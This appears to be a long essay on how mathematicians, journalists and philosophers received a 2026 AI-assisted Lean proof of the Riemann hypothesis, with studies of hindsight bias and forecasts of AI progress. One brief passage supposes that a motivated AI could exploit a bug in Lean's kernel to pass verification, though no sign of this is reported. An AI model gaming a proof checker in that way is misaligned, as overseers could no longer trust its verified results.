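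The zeros matter because each one with real part *β* adds a ripple of height roughly *n^β* to the count of primes up to *n*. October's theorem still allowed errors of about *n*^(7/8), which for *n* = 10²⁴ is a billion times √*n*.

Nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis. Riemann called it "very probable" in 1859. Computers had since checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding a counterexample, and in the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, remembers it from school as something "that everyone believed was true, yet nobody could prove".

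Numerical evidence can mislead, though. The prediction in the table has been too high in every count anyone has made. But in 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low, and the first time seems to come at a number with more than 300 digits. Most experts also believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture until May.

The remark "it was expected" therefore applies to the truth of the theorem but not to the proof. Terence Tao had guessed on the Numberphile podcast that a team of humans and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The evening before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether a proof would take several more years. One reader of his blog, however, had bet a penny that someone would settle the question soon, and could fairly write "I told you".

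### From two thirds of the zeros to all of them

In August, Anthropic had a smaller success that was easy to mistake for a proof of the hypothesis. Anthropic (2026) reported on the 10th that a member of staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros have real part ½. The previous best was 41.6%. Alpöge and a colleague studied the paper, and Anthropic said that a Lean version had passed comparator, the strictest of the usual checks.

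Two days later, Scientific American published Howlett's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, which said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Even a figure of 100%, he wrote, would not have been enough. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, because squares make up one in a thousand of the first million numbers and an ever smaller share after that. Yet there are infinitely many squares, and there could likewise have been zeros in the wrong place.

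This correction was fair and didn't belittle Claude's work. Howlett reported that Claude had tried 650 failed ideas, while its human minders did little more than tell it to "believe in itself". He also quoted James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, who said the problem had needed a real new idea and seemed to have got one. Maynard added that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the full hypothesis.

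The full proof came exactly 100 days after Howlett's article. Maynard may still have been right, because he was talking about August's methods and the November proof uses different ones.

Alpöge says the proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on Weil's simpler version. To show that an equation has few solutions, you build a polynomial that is zero *m* times over at every solution, just as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *d*/*m* solutions. If the degree is 100 and every zero repeats ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

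But ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge had found some promising ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work from there towards the real problem. He and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repeat. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand links for a million numbers. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

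Claude therefore did not prove the hypothesis alone, and the best evidence of this is Alpöge's own account. Alpöge, an expert, had guided the work for months, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. He also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### What the checkers tested

On 20 November, Alpöge posted 17.4 million lines of Lean but no paper. Reading the lines at one per second without stopping would take 201 days.

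Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had set out how to judge such a claim. Torres (2026) lists his four questions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Because the questions were already public, nobody could say that the checkers had made up a standard to suit Claude.

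The first question was unusually easy to answer because Lean's library Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, namely that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the function is infinite but Lean has to give it some value. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement and not an altered version.

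Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's computers, with help from Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

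The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certificate on 21 November, the day after the announcement. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. They had used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof.

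Aaronson pointed out that Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could probably exploit another. He saw no sign that an AI had done so. He wrote that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had.

The certificate covers slightly less than Alpöge announced. He had also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. It implies, for example, that the number of primes ending in each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 stays close to its predicted value. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted on 26 November that the Lean groups had certified only the original hypothesis. Rubinstein's checks cover both, and he explains why the formal statements correctly express the two hypotheses.

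Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on a blog about software and public trust, objected that critics had found "vacuous intermediate definitions" in the code, meaning definitions that nothing satisfies. These are harmless in the middle of a proof. For example, a lemma about primes that equal 4 is true but useless, and it can't be used to prove anything false. A vacuous definition would be a serious fault in the final statement, as it was in the formal version of P versus NP that accidentally put every problem in NP.

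### The 940-page draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second proposed proof, which was separate from Claude's and written by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described Masullo's attempt as "all human, with no AI".

Masullo had started the work about twelve years earlier as a graduate student at Stanford under the number theorist Brian Conrad. His method has nothing obvious in common with Claude's. According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), he takes a formula that Alain Connes had proved for any finite collection of primes and tries to extend it to all primes at once.

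Vakil said the draft was "so far looking good" and that he really hoped it would work. About eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reports that one key calculation may be wrong, another step doesn't follow, and the part meant to draw the final conclusion contains only placeholder text.

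Masullo said the draft was not fit to submit or circulate, that he knew it contained many errors, and that he had meant to spend about a year improving it. It would be unfair to judge him by a version he had not chosen to release. Conrad said he was still revising it heavily, and that the news had left Masullo and Vakil with "two unpalatable options", since the alternative was to let an AI company take the credit first.

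Some reports treated the two proofs as a tie. On 22 November, the day after the Lean certificate, 凤凰网 reported that mathematicians had not conclusively confirmed either proof. APPSO's headline said neither humans nor AI had won, although its article quoted an estimate that the chance of an error in Alpöge's proof was about zero. Number 10 called Masullo's draft a "proof" and Claude's a product of hype.

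If Masullo had produced a proof that every checker accepted, and Claude had produced 940 pages with the ending missing, nobody would have called it a tie. Calling it a tie discounted Claude's work, and for once we can see the discounting directly, because a human and a machine had tried the same problem on the same day.

### Reactions in the first two weeks

Number theorists mostly accepted the result and began trying to understand it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had once told Howlett that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". After compiling the proof himself, he called it "a human triumph, and a day for celebration". He credited the people who built Lean and the language models, but said the most important step may have been "building a machine that can think". He had thought that only a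 formidable AI could prove the hypothesis, and he didn't consider the task any easier after one did.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from that day by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force came first. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's proof of the same thing for the Navier–Stokes equations came second. They had used AI heavily, and their proof closed the loophole people had complained about in September. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

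In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

This was already changing when he spoke. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems, which passed checks by six kernels the next day. It has about 76,000 lines, only about five times as many as the Lean version of the unit distance proof.

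The newspapers and technology sites preferred to write about the unreadable version of the proof. TechSpot called it "unreadable to humans" in its headline, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it "basically incomprehensible" three days after the short version appeared. Many reports also said that a written version ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge had already admitted that this number was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000, but Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, repeated the larger number on 4 December.

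Landymore also described OpenAI's October proofs as similarly incomprehensible. That was unfair to at least the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, which people had cut to five pages. By contrast, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the start of superintelligence.

The public was divided too. Aaronson had jokingly put "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021, in his title. Many people on social media missed the joke and attacked him for belittling the models. Other readers were unimpressed by the theorem, including one who wrote that it "ain't going to pay the bills" and asked for cures for diseases. That objection is an old one. Yates tells a story in which a student asked Euclid what he would gain from geometry, and Euclid had a servant give him three coins and threw him out.

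Others didn't believe the result. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) is about a woman who had supposedly debunked the proof, and about "the many people who amplified her claims". To refute a proof that so many programs have accepted, somebody would have to find either a fault in the formal statement, which is short, or a fault that all the programs share.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

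The most interesting attack came from the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they questioned whether the code is a proof in the sense that matters to mathematicians, though they did not dispute that Lean had accepted it.

They start by arguing that, for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Those ideas came out of existing mathematics, and others could learn them and use them to prove other theorems.

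De Toffoli and Duede then ask what a proof is for. A proof gives you a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians do trust one another outside their own specialities, but in principle any of them can check the proof. They conclude that a proof can do this only if people can understand and share it.

They acknowledge that ordinary written proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, so it is odd that such proofs make anyone certain. The usual explanation is that a mathematician could, in principle, expand a good written proof into a complete formal one. On that view, the written proof is a convenient sketch of an ideal formal proof.

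De Toffoli and Duede think that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal of proof. People can check a written proof because they can understand it, and over centuries mathematicians have developed public ways of finding one another's errors. Formal proofs are also "no panacea for error". The magazine's introduction to the article calls the new ideal a "radical new definition" of proof, as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and Claude has not proved the Riemann hypothesis by that definition.

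Reading the Lean file is not a practical way to convince yourself, but Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks. That still means trusting software, which was Thomas Tymoczko's complaint about the four colour theorem. The old reply, that mathematicians trust referees in much the same way, still applies.

Under the same definition, the fifteen-line computer proof of the Robbins conjecture counts as a proof. On a strict reading, the computer proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture do not, because nobody can follow every case, even though mathematicians have called the first a theorem for fifty years. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that people understood the strategy of those proofs and left only the cases to the machine. That difference is real but temporary, since Alpöge outlined his strategy on the first day and others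 have been filling it in since.

If someone writes a clear account of the argument next year, the Riemann hypothesis will then count as proved by their definition. But it will be no more certain than it was in November. The account will have added an explanation, which is different from a proof.

Some people held this standard before November. De Toffoli argued in 2021 that an argument must be shareable to justify a mathematical belief. Many mathematicians held a looser version, which the Leiden Declaration expressed in June. In July Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain". If somebody tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because two odd numbers can't multiply to an even one. Tao said in a lecture that summer that a result should eventually get "its right proof rather than its first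 proof".

So the demand for understanding would apply equally to a person who posted 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody invented it to belittle Claude. But Tao and Buzzard wanted understanding in addition to proof. Tao assumed in his remark that the first proof is a proof, and he called Alpöge's "an (enormous) Lean-only proof" the day it came out. Fortune's own July definition of a proof, a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim, fits the Lean file.

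De Toffoli and Duede's argument is therefore a fair correction to anyone who says that Claude has explained the primes. Using it to withhold the word "proof" is discounting, because hardly any mathematicians used the word that strictly before. By comparison, people could read and share Masullo's draft, which is how they found its mistakes so quickly, but it still didn't settle anything.

### What an unread proof can settle

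Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". Once somebody proves the hypothesis, the conclusions of all these theorems hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. Yates says this confirms more than a century of work.

One example is a method for testing whether a number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller found a quick calculation that compares a number *n* with a smaller number *a*, and sometimes shows that *n* is not prime. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *n* that isn't prime, some *a* no bigger than 2(ln *n*)² will show it. For a number with 100 digits, you would have to try about 106,000 values of *a*, which a computer can do quickly. If none of them shows that *n* is composite, *n* is prime. Until November, you could say this only if you assumed the hypothesis. (In 2002 three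 computer scientists in India found a different fast method that doesn't need it.)

The November proof doesn't confirm every such theorem. The decimal for 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7, and in 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes have the longest cycle possible. But he assumed a broader version of the hypothesis than the one Alpöge proved, so his theorem is still unconfirmed. Aaronson also thinks that October's partial result already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. That is a fair reason to think the November proof changed less than its fame suggests, though the credit for those consequences would then go to another AI.

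Yates calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37 moment", after the move that convinced Lee Sedol that AlphaGo was creative. The comparison suits Claude's √*X* suggestion better than the whole proof, because Move 37 was a single surprising choice that experts could study, and few people have learned anything yet from the proof's 17 million lines. But Yates was referring more to the occasion than the method, since he expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them.

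The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the $1 million. According to Forshaw, its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing. The rules normally require publication and a two-year wait, so a human would not have had the money by December either. The institute has been flexible about publication before. Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, but the institute offered him the prize after other mathematicians had published full accounts of his work. It has not previously had to decide whether a person should get a prize for a proof in which, by his own account, a machine outpaced him.

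### Getting used to it

When Aaronson's nine-year-old son heard about the proof, he said he wasn't even surprised at this point. He had some reason not to be surprised. As early as August, The Decoder had written that "barely a day goes by" without more news about AI in mathematics. By 24 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, had moved on to who should count as a paper's author.

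Anyone who saw AI solve Navier–Stokes in September and prove half of the Yang–Mills problem in October should have expected more from November than they did in the spring. That is a reason to be less surprised by the theorem, but not to think it matters less. If Alpöge had posted the same file in 2016, it would have proved exactly the same thing and been the mathematical event of the century.

Long articles about the proof were still appearing two weeks later. Forshaw's came out on 4 December, the date on six new OpenAI papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

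Perelman's theorem was about three-dimensional spaces. The smooth conjecture says that if you can match a four-dimensional space with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, you can also match them smoothly. For example, you can stretch a square into a circle without tearing it, but the square's corners prevent the match from being smooth. An "exotic" sphere has no corners and still can't be matched smoothly with the ordinary one. John Milnor discovered the first exotic spheres in 1956, in seven dimensions, and OpenAI's model has now constructed some in four. The main result has a Lean proof.

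GeekRadar's report had the headline "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere". The result does depend on one sphere, since a single exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture. The word "claim" was reasonable on the first day, before outsiders had checked the formal statement. Reporters had also used it for the Riemann proof, whose certificate arrived within a day, so it will soon be clear whether they use the word only until a result is checked or keep using it afterward.

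## Experiments and forecasts that test the pattern

People who collect remarks about AI tend to keep the striking ones, such as Hofstadter's change of mind about chess. Psychologists can get better evidence by recruiting hundreds of ordinary people, telling only some of them something about AI, and comparing the two groups' answers.

### An article about AI and an article about trees

Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants to test whether news about AI changes what people think makes us human, an idea close to Tesler's.

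The researchers first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. People thought AI came fairly close to humans on ten of them, including using logic and language and remembering things. They thought it was far behind on the other ten, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

About 800 other people then read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read about the remarkable attributes of trees. All of them then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seemed to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. A later study got the same result just by mentioning that AI was improving.

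But the ratings for logic, language and the other shared attributes did not fall. Santoro and Monin had expected them to, as they would if people were moving the goalposts. Their participants apparently saw love as more human without seeing logic as less so. That puts them closer to the Fields Medallists than to the players of Aaronson's shell game, since the medallists accept that AI solves important problems and put more weight on understanding.

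The experiment is therefore good evidence that news about AI changes what people say is special about humans, but weak evidence for the AI effect as Tesler meant it. Participants didn't judge whether a task needs intelligence or how much credit a machine deserves. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin also give the direction of the change but not its size. They note that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and wonder whether people who now use these models every day still feel threatened.

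### The same work under another label

Experiments that change only the label on a piece of work come closer to measuring discounting. In *Defending humankind* (2023), Kobe Millet and three colleagues ran four such experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when the label said that AI had made it. The effect was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, which is some of the best evidence for Alexander's suggestion that our egos are fragile.

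More recent experiments had similar results. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which people felt less awe at art they believed was AI-made, and then less empathy for whoever it depicted. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in an online exchange designed to help strangers become close. The replies were prepared in advance, some by people and some by a language model. In the emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the model than to the human partners, but only when the model was labelled as human.

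*Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,039 people in which an AI label lowered ratings of creativity in some cases but not others.

People can also infer who made a picture from how much they like it. According to its subtitle, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) is about people who love AI-generated art and think a human made it. If viewers credit the good pictures to humans, the pictures they remember as AI art will mostly be the bad ones. They could then form a low opinion of AI art even if it hurt no one's pride.

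It is sometimes fair to care about the label, because the author can be part of what people value. Someone who confides in a stranger wants to know whether anyone is listening, and a painting of grief may mean less if the painter never grieved. But a theorem such as "every even number above 2 is composite" is equally true whoever proves it.

The experiment closest to mathematics is about research in general. Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgements of research co-created by generative AI*, asked 402 people about a scientist who hands part of a project to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants thought it less acceptable to use the model, trusted the scientist less with future projects, and expected the results to be less accurate and of lower quality. All three differences were around 0.8 standard deviations, large enough that the average rating for the model would be below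 nearly 80% of the ratings for the student.

But these participants were predicting the quality of work they had not seen. They did so in 2023, when language models often invented references, so it was reasonable to expect more mistakes from the model. They would have been discounting its work if they had checked two identical reports and still rated the one attributed to the model lower.

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which mathematicians judge the same proof under different authors' names. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take an obscure theorem from OpenAI's October release, rewrite the proof so that its style didn't reveal its origin, and send it to mathematicians under either a person's name or an AI system's. Everyone should also get the Lean certificate, since without one it is sensible to trust some authors more than others. They would then rate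 how original and important the proof is.

By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference you hope to detect, in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as Niszczota and Conway's would take only 25 mathematicians per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 400 per group, and it might be hard to persuade that many to read a proof carefully.

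### Hindsight and effort

People who say that a result was expected may honestly remember expecting it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other four groups that a different outcome was the true one. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

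| Outcome | Average estimate if told nothing | Average estimate if told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People thought the ending they heard was more likely than the students who had heard no ending did, whichever ending it was. Since they had all read the same passage but heard different endings, they could not all have been right about what it implied. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but they still couldn't ignore it.

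Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also ran a study that followed the same people over time. Before Richard Nixon visited Peking and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they had to recall their estimates. For events they thought had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

Hindsight bias explains the response "it was expected" well, but it isn't specific to machines. Nixon's diplomacy also looked inevitable afterwards, as do theorems proved by people. Even a mathematician's sincere memory of having expected an AI proof is therefore weak evidence that they did expect it.

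Experiments have also found that people rate work lower when they think it took less time, which resembles the complaint that a machine's proof came too easily. In 2004 Justin Kruger and three colleagues asked people to judge a poem. Those told that the poet had spent 18 hours on it thought it was better than those told it had taken four. In another experiment, people compared two abstract paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they were told had taken longer, as did people with expertise in art.

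Kruger's team called people's use of effort as a rough guide to quality the effort heuristic. They found that it had more influence when quality was harder to judge. In their last experiment, which used pictures of medieval armour, the number of hours supposedly spent making the armour mattered more when the picture was blurry.

Magni and colleagues connect this to AI. Their participants consistently thought AI had put in less effort than a human would, even when they didn't rate the work as less creative. When they did rate it lower, this perception accounted for the lower ratings.

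If mathematicians are like these participants, the effort behind a proof should hardly affect whether they believe a theorem with a Lean certificate, because its correctness is unambiguous. Effort could affect how deep or original they think the proof is, which is much harder to judge. Someone who hears that OpenAI's model averaged only about three hours of computing per problem in October may well admire its proof about Landau–Siegel zeros less.

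### Who expected what

Written forecasts are the best check on the claim that an AI achievement "was expected", and they mostly contradict it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

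Todd says his own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He thinks one mistake was treating an early rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

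Specialists in AI were no better at forecasting when it would solve the hardest problems in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024, over a thousand researchers answered a similar question, and their median date was later, around 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the second survey.

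Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about a climate technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores the tournament, found that both superforecasters and subject experts expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they did. In the same tournament, forecasters gave AI almost no chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did so.

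Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides one good counterexample to Todd's "almost everyone". It describes a survey of 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost perfect, and they were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
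|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| AI experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened |
| Epoch AI's 421 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's 421 | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI's 421 | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

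Todd's timing also slightly biases his results toward finding forecasts that were too low. He published in October, but several of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. This bias can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 32% and 94%, but it is a reason to score the forecasts again in January.

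The exact wording of a question can matter even more. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a year later, so these forecasts look bad.

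However, LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, so the institute's two-year wait applies. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of that rule. He gave 2030, when the rule mattered less, a 40% chance, about twice the typical expert's figure. Mayland may prove right about 2027, even though the mathematics came sooner than most people expected.

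The panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, so they can fairly say they half expected September's news. The rest gave lower odds and can't fairly claim that. Some of them had written down their reasons, including one who thought that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

Optimists have been just as wrong, though. When Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion, in a talk published in 1958, they also forecast that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, 28 years late, and the importance of that result is debatable. The first result that the best mathematicians found exciting for its own sake came about 58 years late. People who had heard such promises all their careers had a reasonable argument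 for ignoring new ones in 2024, because that rule had worked for more than half a century, though it later stopped working.

### Crediting machines with too much

The most famous case of people overrating a machine is ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, split the sentence around them, and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits the pattern "*something* you *something* me", so the program puts the second *something*, "hate", into the gap in "What makes you think I … you?" The same rule would work for a made-up verb, because it doesn't depend on what the word means.

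Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed at how readily sensible people believed the program understood them. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect, and it is roughly the opposite of the AI effect.

Weizenbaum also described the AI effect in the opening of his 1966 paper on ELIZA. Once someone explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He wanted that to happen to ELIZA, and he was right to, because the explanation lets you predict how the program will fail. If you tell ELIZA that your brother has died and ask a minute later how many people have died, it can't work out the answer because it has no rule for doing so.

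This suggests that "it only does X" is a fair correction when knowing X should lower your expectations of what the system can do next. Knowing ELIZA's rules should lower them, but knowing that AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a search doesn't help you beat it and shouldn't make you expect it to lose.

The ELIZA effect appeared again in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine decided that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, largely because of conversations in which it produced text about having feelings and fearing being switched off. Google said he was "anthropomorphizing" the model and fired him, as Stanford HAI notes.

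Sceptics pointed out that language models like LaMDA carry on whatever conversation a person starts. Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd behaviour of AI, showed this by interviewing another model, GPT-3, as if it were a squirrel, and it described its life as one. The sceptics were right that LaMDA's claims to have feelings were very weak evidence that it had any, though their argument doesn't prove that it felt nothing.

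People who doubted AI were also right about radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years. Five years later hospitals still needed them, partly because reading images is only part of their job. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly. In October 2025, people who doubted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems were proved right within days.

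### Whose predictions people remember

People rarely quote sceptical predictions that turned out to be correct. If someone said in 1958 that no computer would prove an important theorem by 1968, they were right, but nobody has much reason to repeat it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, is a partial exception. In 1965 he attacked the optimism of Simon and his colleagues, pointing out that a ten-year-old had beaten one of their chess programs. Two years later a better program beat Dreyfus, and AI researchers enjoyed telling the story for decades. But he was right that they had badly underestimated how long their goals would take. It took another thirty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion.

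A scorecard's result can also depend on which predictions it includes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public forecasts about AI. In early September, it counted one success among the five it had settled, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. The four failures, which included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, had all promised too much too soon. Seven weeks later, Todd concluded from a different set of forecasts that nearly everyone had expected too little. Both can be correct, because loud predictions come disproportionately from optimists, while surveys also reach people who think a milestone is decades away but don't publicize that view.

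Short quotations also distort the record. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He was denying that a proof was clearly coming, which was true, and Willison (2025) reproduced more of what he wrote, including his remark that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome. Without that context, his answer looks like a blunder sixteen months later. Gary Marcus's response to a forecast from the same month is harder to defend. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made one of the few forecasts that anticipated AI's success with such problems, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

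In June 2025 Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute told MIT Technology Review that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems, a remark reproduced in Mind Curiosities' *What's next for AI and math*. Fifteen months later OpenAI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Bridson was wrong, but that doesn't mean he discounts AI achievements. He would be discounting this one if he now said that the problem had never been a serious test.

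Even an accurate collection of quotations can make it look as if people changed their standards when nobody did. Suppose 100 experts each name the one task that would convince them a machine is intelligent, and ten experts choose each of ten tasks, including chess, Go and solving a Millennium problem. None of them ever changes their choice. When a machine wins at chess, ten experts are convinced and 90 say that chess was never the real test. When a machine wins at Go, 80 still name some other test. A journalist who calls a few experts each time will hear a new standard after every success and conclude that experts keep changing it.

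Testing whether people really do this requires asking the same people before and after the event, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with Nixon's visits. LEAP is well placed to do so because it surveys the same panel over several years and records their reasons. In 2025, some sceptics on the panel wrote that a Millennium problem would need "truly out of the box thinking". LEAP could now ask them whether the Navier–Stokes proof involved that kind of thinking.

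## How an AI proof of P ≠ NP would be received

In early December 2026, P versus NP was still open, and Lance Fortnow and Scott Aaronson disagreed in public about whether it would stay open for long.

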